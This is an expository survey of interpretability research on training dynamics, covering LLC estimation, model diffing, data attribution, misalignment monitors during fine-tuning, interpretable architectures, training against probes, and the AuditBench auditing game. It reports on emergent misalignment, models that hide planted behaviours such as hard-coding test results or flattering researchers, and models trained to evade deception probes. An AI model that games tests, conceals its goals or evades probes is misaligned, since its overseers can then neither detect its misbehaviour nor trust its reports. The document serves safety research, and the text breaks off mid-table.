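The samples come from a distribution that favours low loss and closeness to w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w*|²)

Here n is the number of data points, β controls how strongly the samples favour low loss, and γ controls how close they stay to w*. The software generates samples by taking gradient steps with random noise added. The estimator is exact on the simplest example. If the loss is w² and γ is 0, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2.

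If the LLC rises between checkpoints, more directions in weight space affect the loss, which usually means the model has become more complex. If it falls, the model has moved to a simpler solution, in which the weights can vary more without affecting the loss. In small transformers, changes in the LLC coincide with known stages of development, such as the formation of specialised heads, but the LLC alone isn't enough to identify what formed.

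Calculating it separately for each attention head helps with that. In a 2025 study of a two-layer transformer, heads of the same type had similar curves over training, even though the researchers hadn't specified which types to look for. Heads that had memorised many common token sequences had higher values than heads that followed a simple algorithm, such as induction. The researchers also found a previously undocumented circuit for common token sequences.

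Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Pythia is a public model family with checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The true LLC of a large transformer is unknown, so the researchers compared their estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress. When the researchers compressed models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates measure some kind of complexity, but it doesn't show that they are close to the true values. In 2026, researchers applied a related method, described below, to a reward model with 9 billion weights.

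In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) criticise the usual estimator. They found that with standard settings, sampling moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so the samples no longer describe the neighbourhood of the trained model. A γ large enough to prevent this dominates the distribution, so the samples reflect little besides γ.

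They also tested whether this kind of geometry tracks a real mechanism. First they used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit that Pythia-1B uses to match closing brackets to opening ones. Then, for each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints, they measured how sharply small changes in that component's weights would alter the model's predictions. This measurement gives the part of the LLC estimate that depends on curvature.

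Changes in this measure between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the components' causal effects. But the correlation came largely from a trend shared across the whole model, so the measure is a poor guide to which component is changing. Other measures were more specific to individual components. Pythia-1B also learned the task only partially. With four types of bracket, it predicted the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time.

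### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can learn what one stage of training did by comparing two checkpoints instead of following the whole run. This is called model diffing. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to find what changed in GPT-4o when fine-tuning on bad advice made the model broadly misaligned.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, using text from its pretraining data. They then ran the model on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most. To find out which of these controlled misalignment, they steered the original model with each one. Ten features had the strongest effect without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

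They labelled the most effective one "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. It was also active in every misaligned model they examined.

The steering makes this result much more convincing than the initial list of 1,000 features, which could include many side effects of fine-tuning. But the team had trained the dictionary on the model as it was before fine-tuning, so the method was suited to finding existing features that fine-tuning had strengthened. It could easily miss a mechanism that fine-tuning had created.

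Other tools train one dictionary on both models and look for features that appear in only one of them. These tools tend to find differences that aren't real, because the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model, and fine-tuning can make an old feature look new by rotating its direction. Suppose a feature for confessing past mistakes appears only in the fine-tuned model. Barez and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the original couldn't represent the same thing.

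Comparing two models may not require examining their internals. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model reads many pairs of answers from two models and summarises how they differ. On many dimensions it matched a method based on sparse autoencoders, and it found more abstract differences in behaviour.

### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Model diffing can show what a stage of training changed, but not which examples changed it. Training data attribution tries to find those examples. The simplest approach searches the training data for the model's exact words. A tool called OLMoTrace can do this across trillions of tokens. It finds phrases that the model may have memorised, but it can't explain an answer that combines many sources.

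Gradients can reveal influence without any shared wording. When a model trains on one example, the update moves the weights by −η · g_train, where η is the learning rate and g_train is the gradient of the loss on that example. If the step is small, the loss on a test example changes by roughly this movement multiplied by the test example's own gradient, g_test. Therefore

predicted fall in test loss = η · (g_train · g_test)

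If the learning rate is 0.1, the training gradient is (2, 1) and the test gradient is (1, −1), the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so the predicted fall in test loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The update changes the first weight by −0.2, which lowers the test loss by 0.2, and the second by −0.1, which raises it by 0.1. A negative dot product would mean that the training example had made the model worse on the test example.

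The prediction does not include curvature. If the test loss curved upwards with a second derivative of 1 for each weight, curvature would add ½ × (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.025 to the loss, so the loss would actually fall by 0.075.

A method called TracIn evaluates the dot product at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results. Researchers can then see when in training an example had the most influence on a prediction. The sum is approximate, because the gradients also change between checkpoints.

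An example's contribution to the actual training run can be quite different from the effect of removing it and retraining. Suppose the training data contain the same fact twice. The first copy lowers the loss on a question about that fact from 2.0 to 1.2, and the second lowers it from 1.2 to 1.0. If developers delete the first copy and retrain, the remaining copy lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.2. The final loss is only 0.2 higher than in the original run, although the deleted copy had lowered it by 0.8 in that run.

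Influence functions estimate the effect of retraining without doing it. They ask how the final weights would change if one example counted slightly more:

rate of change in test loss = −g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It accounts for how the rest of the data would pull the weights back. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Neither is usually true of large networks, and Barez and colleagues report that the original version performs poorly in practice. A newer version drops the first assumption and looks for weights that stay close to those of the existing model.

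Experiments can answer both questions more directly, but they require more training. To answer the question about the run that took place, researchers can reload a checkpoint and continue training once with the data in question and once without it. The question about retraining requires them to start again from the beginning. One group trained three models with 6.9 billion weights each on differently filtered versions of the same data, using 550 billion tokens per model. The filtering kept the models from learning the knowledge the researchers had chosen as a stand-in for dangerous biology.

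Deleting training data can also have effects that no score for a single example would predict. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, removing some people's personal information from the training data made the model memorise more of other people's.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, combined attribution with retraining. They studied a 9-billion-weight reward model that tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. As in LLC estimation, they sampled weight settings near the trained ones. For each pair of answers in the training data, they checked whether the loss on that pair rose and fell together with the loss on a benchmark across these samples. If it did, making the pair count more in training should lower the benchmark loss. They calculated how much each pair should count and retrained the model.

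On questions where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. Where the right answer had those features, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The researchers had intended this trade-off, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The new weights also unintentionally lowered accuracy on requests that look sensitive but that a model should answer. The researchers traced this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by ablation. The same weights also reduced the style bias in a 27-billion-parameter model, which suggests that they reflect something about the data as well as the original model.

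### Early warning

If mechanisms form before behaviour changes, developers could use internal measurements to spot signs of misbehaviour before ordinary tests detect it. Barez and colleagues cite three studies of internal or early signals during fine-tuning, all relevant to emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature was active in models whose fine-tuning data contained 5% incorrect answers, although their behavioural evaluation found no misalignment in those models. This means the feature appeared at a lower share of bad data than misalignment did, not that it appeared earlier in training. The study doesn't show that the model with 5% bad data would have become misaligned if training had continued, so the signal might equally count as a false alarm.

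Another study, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, found activation directions for traits such as malice and flattery. Shifts in the model's activations along these directions during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in its personality. Projecting the training data onto the directions before fine-tuning also flagged data that would cause such changes. The third study, by Zhang and colleagues, found that signals available before fine-tuning predict how aligned the resulting model will be. Barez and colleagues give no lead times or false-alarm rates when they describe these two studies.

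In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights during fine-tuning. For each model, they found activation directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing its activations on prompts that told it to show the trait with those on prompts that told it not to. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the model's average activations had moved along each direction. A small statistical model, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, converted the seven measurements into an estimated misalignment rate. The monitor raised an alarm if the estimate was above 6%.

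On datasets it had not seen, the monitor based on the internal signal missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor based on the training loss did much worse, missing 47.0% of dangerous checkpoints and raising false alarms on 15.9% of safe ones.

However, the monitor rarely gave early warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the behavioural tests did in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after them in four. The mean lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was 0. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers had fitted the monitor to the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, not a future one. They recommend using it to decide when to run behavioural tests, which take more resources. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so some may have been early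 warnings.

Nearly half of the checkpoints in this test were dangerous. If only one in a hundred were dangerous, about two thirds of the alarms would be false.

The monitor didn't always transfer to new conditions. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibration, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it to that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and refitting didn't fully solve that problem.

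Frequent behavioural tests may be enough to catch the misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps during a 40-step fine-tuning run on such code. At the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, the models had already learned 93% of the task on average. A team that tested this often could keep that checkpoint and discard the later ones without examining activations. To be useful here, internal monitoring would have to take fewer resources than these tests or detect something they miss.

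What the monitors detect is also in some doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as more brittle than earlier work implied, and finds only limited evidence that it has a stable internal signature. Some of the misalignment may come from superficial properties of the fine-tuning data. The measured start of misalignment also depends on the test. Domingues and colleagues found that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide large changes in individual behaviours, and that deception increased especially consistently across models. A monitor might therefore seem to give early warning only because the behavioural test it is compared with doesn't measure the first behaviour to change.

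Most other evidence on early warning comes from researchers who analyse a mechanism after training and then find traces of it in earlier checkpoints. This shows that a signal existed, but not that anyone would have recognised it at the time. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. They do cite one forecast of reward hacking, with an AUROC of 0.82. It relied on measures such as the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of the model's outputs, which developers can track without identifying any mechanism.

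### The cost of following a run

Studying a run in this way requires many checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 32-billion-weight model takes up 64 gigabytes, so 154 copies need nearly 10 terabytes. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's internal records, which add to the storage. The number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Ji and colleagues measured 144 components at 154 checkpoints, which comes to more than 22,000 measurements for a model with only about a billion weights.

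Widely spaced checkpoints can miss the period when a mechanism forms. Induction heads formed within a window of about 2.5 billion tokens. With batches of 8 million tokens, like those of the larger Olmo 3 model, that window would last only about 310 steps. A team that saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps could find no induction heads in one checkpoint and a complete set in the next.

Features also drift. Their directions keep moving for some time after their meaning has settled, and a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on others. If a probe for deception gives weaker readings as training goes on, the model may have become less deceptive, or the relevant direction may have moved away from the probe. Retraining the probe at each checkpoint can help distinguish these explanations, but each retraining requires new activations and labels that are still correct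 for the changed model.

Few results come from frontier models. The OpenAI comparison used GPT-4o, a large commercial model, but only before and after short fine-tuning runs. The studies that followed pretraining in detail used much smaller models. Barez and colleagues describe how developers could act on such measurements during a run. Developers would track an internal quantity, set an acceptable range in advance, change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint if the quantity left that range, and then test whether the change had worked. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out all of them at scale.

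## Making models easier to interpret through training and design

Developers can also try to build models that are easier to understand, either by rewarding interpretability during training or by choosing a suitable architecture. These are two of Hubinger's three routes. Some researchers want to go further and use interpretability tools to decide what a model learns, but critics object that this could ruin the tools.

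### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron takes input from all the numbers the previous layer passes on, so tracing a computation means following thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly 0. After each update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to 0, gradually reducing the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

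The models learned to continue Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. They measured a circuit's size by its number of nonzero weights.

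A weak model might have small circuits because it does little, so Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Disabling only the circuits severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

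Another circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. It decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all tokens so far and comparing the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list has 0.1, so the model can tell them apart. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has also dropped to 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a flat one. The real model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake. Knowing the mechanism let the researchers predict behaviour on new inputs, which is the kind of understanding Sharkey and colleagues ask for.

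The bracket circuit is much harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some minor components add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They found that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, but they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

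Sparse models might still help people understand dense ones. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results suggest that the dense model has similar signals, but not that it computes them in the same way.

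A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether people can explain single weights. This is a stricter test, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as a small Pythia model. Gao and colleagues caution that some concepts in their models are still spread over several units that also do other work, and that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

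### A layer of labelled concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, constrains a much smaller part of the computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Between the transformer and the final step that scores each token, they inserted a layer that represents human-readable concepts. The score of a token is a sum:

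score = Σ (strength of each concept × its effect on the token) + contribution of everything else

The last term is needed because no list of concepts can cover everything in a text. If the word "goal" gets 2.0 from "football", 0.5 from "ambition" and 0.7 from everything else, its total score is 3.2, and removing "football" lowers it by exactly 2.0. This works because Steerling computes its scores from these concepts. A sparse autoencoder can't guarantee the same result, because it only approximates the activations of a finished model.

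The sum is exact only for the last step. The concept layer contains 4% of the weights, and the transformer below it computes how strongly each concept applies. An attribution can therefore show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the transformer computed that "football" applied to the text.

Guide Labs needed concept labels for a lot of text to train the layer, so it built a system called Atlas. Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts and trained a model to label more text. Atlas has labelled over a trillion tokens, one passage at a time.

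Guide Labs also attributes Steerling's output to words in the input and to training data. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Because masked tokens are normal input for the model, researchers can mask a word to measure its influence without creating the unnatural activations that make ablation hard to interpret. For training data, Guide Labs retrieves examples similar to the output. These may have influenced the output, but similarity doesn't establish that they caused it.

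Madsen and colleagues' boldest claim is that interpretability improves with scale. They trained ordinary and diffusion models, with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. They report that the layer reduced performance slightly and that this reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concept labels more accurately, separated labelled concepts more cleanly from the remainder, relied more on the concepts for their output and had concept directions that better matched their labels. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

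Guide Labs did all of this testing on its own models, with measures it had defined. Any more capable model should also show some of the same improvement, because it should be better at predicting labels, as at other classification tasks, even if its internal computation is no easier to follow. The greater reliance on concepts is stronger evidence of interpretability, because it means the attributions cover more of what determines the output.

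The trend fits an older idea from Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research. According to Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah expected that concepts inside models would become clearer as models grew more capable, up to roughly human level, and then become increasingly alien. Steerling's list of human concepts couldn't describe alien ones, so they would end up in "everything else". If that remainder grew in a future model, it could be an early sign of alien concepts.

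### Showing a model where to look

Another approach uses human expertise to guide training. In *Taking Training Seriously*, Coglianese and Crum (2024) argue that regulators increasingly expect human oversight of how developers build high-risk systems, and that developers should meet this expectation by guiding training in this way. They claim this also makes models easier to explain, and illustrate it with image classifiers.

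People can guide training in three places. They can change the data, for example by blurring parts of an image that experts consider irrelevant. They can change the architecture so that its attention imitates human attention. Or they can add a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification error + λ × (difference between the model's heat map and the expert's)

A heat map marks the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the model's decision. Suppose one hospital prints a code in the corner of its chest scans, and most of its patients are ill. A classifier could do well by reading the code. If a radiologist marks the lungs on each scan, training can penalize the classifier when its heat map differs from those marks, which pushes it to use the lungs instead. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which this kind of training improved both the explanations and the models' performance on new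 images.

Guidance can evidently change which information a model uses, which is valuable, but the claim about explainability is weaker. Two classifiers can use the same patch of lung and compute different things from it, so a heat map that matches a radiologist's shows only which part of the image the model used, and it may not show even that reliably. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that researchers dispute whether these maps are faithful, since simple changes to how the images are prepared can distort them. If a map misrepresents what the model does, training the model to match an expert's map may make the explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

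Coglianese and Crum list other limitations too. Expert annotations are expensive, the model learns experts' mistakes, and a model that outperforms the experts may have little left to learn from them. They also suggest that regulators could review a system less strictly if its developer had documented human guidance during training. But regulators would still need to check what the model learned, because such a record only describes what people did.

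### Choosing what to learn from an example

Experts who mark up images decide before training what a model should pay attention to. Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, wants developers to be able to see what each example is about to teach a model and accept only part of it. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay Goodfire published in February 2026, compares current training to steering a bus by its rear-view mirror, because developers mostly find out what a model has learned after the fact.

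Goodfire's example is a text that does basic arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire computes a value for each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

value = average over tokens of (feature's activity × (feature's direction · gradient))

The gradient measures how the loss would change if the activations changed. Suppose at one token the arithmetic feature has an activity of 2 and a dot product of −0.3, which multiply to −0.6. The pirate feature has an activity of 3 and a dot product of −0.4, which multiply to −1.2. Both values are negative, so strengthening either feature would lower the loss. The pressure towards pirate speech is twice as strong at this token. Goodfire's real analysis also found pressure towards encouraging language and towards sentences that begin with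 "So", which have nothing to do with arithmetic.

Because the features have labels, a user could write "stop talking like a pirate" and software could find the parts of the update to leave out. Goodfire imagines a language model doing this for every training example, guided by a written set of principles. Ordinary training on insecure code, for instance, can also make a model malicious. A developer who could see this happening might be able to keep the programming lesson and discard the rest.

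Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient is not enough to prevent a model from learning pirate speech, because the training data still reward it and the model learns to produce it another way. The company writes that suitable algorithms exist and names several methods that inspired its own, including the reweighting of training data that Wang and colleagues tested on a reward model. But the pirate example only demonstrates how to split an update, without showing how to train a model on just one part of it.

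Goodfire calls this way of splitting the update "somewhat hacky". It shows which features would help the model predict the text, which isn't quite the same as what the new weights will do. The labels can also go out of date as features drift. Dictionaries vary with the random seed, so the lessons developers could choose from would depend partly on which dictionary they used. Goodfire says its current techniques work on relatively simple behaviours.

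### Adding a trait to keep the model from learning it

In one of the methods that inspired Goodfire, developers try to stop a model from becoming malicious during fine-tuning by making it more malicious while it trains.

They do this with persona vectors, the kind of direction that Runjin Chen and colleagues used to flag risky training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers find one automatically from a written description of a trait:

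persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Developers compute a vector for a trait at several layers and keep the one that steers the model most strongly. Subtracting it from a finished model's activations suppresses the trait. In preventative steering, developers instead add the vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

A model with a single weight w shows why this can work. Its output is w + s, where s is the steering, and the target output in the training data is 1, so the loss is (w + s − 1)². Without steering, training moves w from 0 to 1. With s = 1, the loss is already 0 when w is 0, so w doesn't move, and the output returns to 0 when the developers remove the steering. If they add too little steering, say s = 0.6, training moves w to 0.4.

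In a real model, the direction may also carry something the developers want the model to learn. Nadaf ran into this problem when he removed activation patterns during fine-tuning. Developers also have to know in advance which trait to guard against. For example, they could have chosen a vector for malice before training on insecure code only if they had expected the code to teach malice.

### A reward taken from activations

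*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), published by Goodfire, describes a different use of interpretability in training. The researchers tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact, in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. A stronger model with web search can check such claims, but running it throughout reinforcement learning is expensive. The researchers used such a model to label a large set of claims and corrections, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate its judgements.

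The system has four probes. One finds factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. If the estimate reaches 0.7, Gemma has to decide, in a separate context, whether to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. The other two probes score withdrawals and corrections, and their scores supply most of the reward.

The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes a correction, the copy processes that text, and the probes use the copy's activations. Training can therefore increase the reward only by changing the text, not by directly changing the activations that the probes measure. It might still find text that gets an undeserved score, so the researchers also had the original Gemma judge whether each correction was readable and specific.

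With probes, the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using the stronger model instead would have cost about $344,000.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, which has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its own answer made the model more accurate afterwards | 35 |
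| Corrections and withdrawals dealt with false claims | 13 |

Using the trained model without the probes would keep only the first part. The full system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the best. With the same monitoring and its corrections inserted into the answer, an untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31%. Training improved on that, but much of the benefit came from catching mistakes while the model was writing.

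Prasad and colleagues checked for some obvious side effects. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't improved by saying less. Its scores on most benchmarks hardly changed, but its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The same stronger model produced the training labels and graded the results, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both. The researchers also audited its labels by hand.

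Goodfire also says in its essay that the approach held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and that, surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The paper describes a run of 360 steps. On the trained model, the monitoring probes had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so they missed 44% of the false claims.

However, the reward never depended on the scores of the probes that detect hallucinations. It is reassuring that they still worked after training, but this is little evidence of what happens to a probe that is itself the training target. The relevant test is of the two reward probes. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 corrections, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model, and the success rates were almost the same. This is direct evidence, from one model and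 one random seed, that the reward probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues write that more training could still lead a model to evade the probes.

### When training breaks the tool

Training a model against a detector can teach it to escape detection while the unwanted behaviour remains. Many safety researchers therefore oppose using interpretability tools in training at all. Steven Byrnes quotes two well-known versions of this objection in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, thezvi called using interpretability tools in training "the most forbidden technique", because developers need these tools to find out when a model misbehaves. The same concern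 motivates OpenAI's rule that graders should not see a model's written reasoning.

Suppose a model deceives users in 20% of its answers, and a probe flags nearly all of them. Developers train the model to avoid setting off the probe, which then flags only 1% of answers. The model might now deceive users in 1% of its answers, or it might do so in 15%, with the probe missing most cases. The probe gives the same result either way, so the developers have lost their independent check even if the training worked.

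Hubinger made this a separate requirement in his tech tree, called robustness to training. A tool meets the requirement if its answers are still correct after developers train a model on its output. A tool can be very accurate on ordinary models and still fail this test. To run the test, researchers need another way to check the model's behaviour. Prasad and colleagues had one, since anyone can look up whether a factual claim is true. For deception, researchers would have to rely mostly on model organisms whose behaviour they already know.

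In Hubinger's account, Olah compares feedback on a model's internal process to asking students to show their work. Olah thinks this feedback could help train a model to make decisions for the right reasons, which rating only its answers can't do, but could also produce a model that only looks transparent.

### Replies to the objection

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) accepts that the risk is real but wants researchers to measure it. He points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Internals might also make some goals easier to specify, for example by showing whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

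Nanda expects the danger to depend on the method. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. If the training data strongly reward a behaviour, a model can fit them only by getting round whatever blocks it. If the data also allow a harmless solution, the intervention only has to make the harmful one less attractive. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice is an example of the second case, since a model can learn to give the advice without becoming malicious in general. Nanda cites his work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions from the activations during training, and says that it "seems to somewhat work". Goodfire calls the same principle "not fighting backprop".

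Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain regularly, say every 100 steps. Each new probe finds whatever signal is left, and training then acts against that probe, so the model may end up with nothing a probe can detect. If the probe stays fixed, he thinks developers could probably train a new one on the finished model. He presents this as an intuition and lists it among the questions researchers still have to test, along with whether training against a probe also damages other tools, such as activation oracles.

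A commenter defended the objection by arguing that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable they can check its activations. If they train on the activations, they have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that one may still work when another fails. He also doubts there is much to lose yet, because he doesn't know of a lie detector he would trust. The commenter expected companies to adopt any useful technique until somebody proved that it hid misbehaviour, and thought the burden of proof should instead fall on those who want to use it.

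Byrnes goes further towards the critics. He thinks that using these tools to train language models in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the tools become so good that no bad thought can escape them. His defence concerns a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward seems to depend on what a person believes. In his simplified model,

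value of a plan = w · b

where b represents the system's beliefs about the plan and w its desires. Prediction errors change b, and rewards change only w. A detector can examine b and influence the reward without creating a gradient that pushes b to hide anything. In a language model, by contrast, the same weights hold both beliefs and desires.

A few days later he added a correction that if the system happens to come up with a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, the reward can still make it choose that plan more often. He considers his design less obviously doomed than the usual one but has no experiments to support it. Commenters suggested trying it in language models by letting the reward change only the weights responsible for desires, though nobody knows whether such weights exist.

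Goodfire replies that developers could use some interpretability tools for training and keep others for testing. Training tools run at every step, so they have to use little compute, and sparse autoencoders would suit this. A final test happens only once, so developers could use activation oracles or AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

Training a model with one interpretability tool and testing it with another works better when the tools have different blind spots. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 situations, and training removes the 900 that the first tool can detect. If the second tool also detects 90% of cases and its blind spots are unrelated to the first tool's, it will find about 90 of the remaining 100. If both tools miss the same cases, it will find none, and the model will pass the test. Goodfire acknowledges that many current tools share assumptions about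 how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. It describes this approach as hypothetical and says developers would have to test any such solution extensively before using it in a frontier training run.

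## Whether access to internals helps auditors

Researchers can use model organisms to test directly whether interpretability tools help people find problems in a model. They give one to an investigator who doesn't know which behaviour they planted, and count how often the investigator names it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this method, called an auditing game, in which a tool's score is its uplift:

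uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Suppose investigators find the behaviour in 40 of 100 audits when they can only chat with the model, and in 55 of 100 when they can also read its activations. The uplift from reading activations is 15 percentage points. A tool that reveals only what a few good questions would have revealed has zero uplift, even if its output looks impressive.

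### A benchmark of 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some models give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some write programs that pass impossible tests by hard-coding the expected results.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, showed it. During an audit, the system prompt identifies every model as PRISM-4. Each model also received either weaker or stronger training against admitting the behaviour, so there are four models per behaviour.

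Earlier auditing games relied on human investigators. In one from 2025, three of four teams found a hidden objective. But people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agent questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses. Another model judges whether any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. With each of 13 sets of tools, the researchers audited every model 16 times, for a total of 896 audits per set.

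This scoring is generous because an auditor who reported ten suspicions about a real model would still have to find out which one was true. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the success rate also doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The researchers then added three black-box techniques:

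- **Prefilling** forces the model's answer to begin with words that the investigator chooses.
- **User sampling** has the model write the user's next message instead of an answer.
- **Text completion** has the model continue a piece of text outside any conversation.

These techniques can bring out things that the model learned in training but wouldn't write as an assistant. On their own they made no difference, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. When a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and gave the agent all the outputs, success rose to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user sampling and 58.0% with text completion.

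The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
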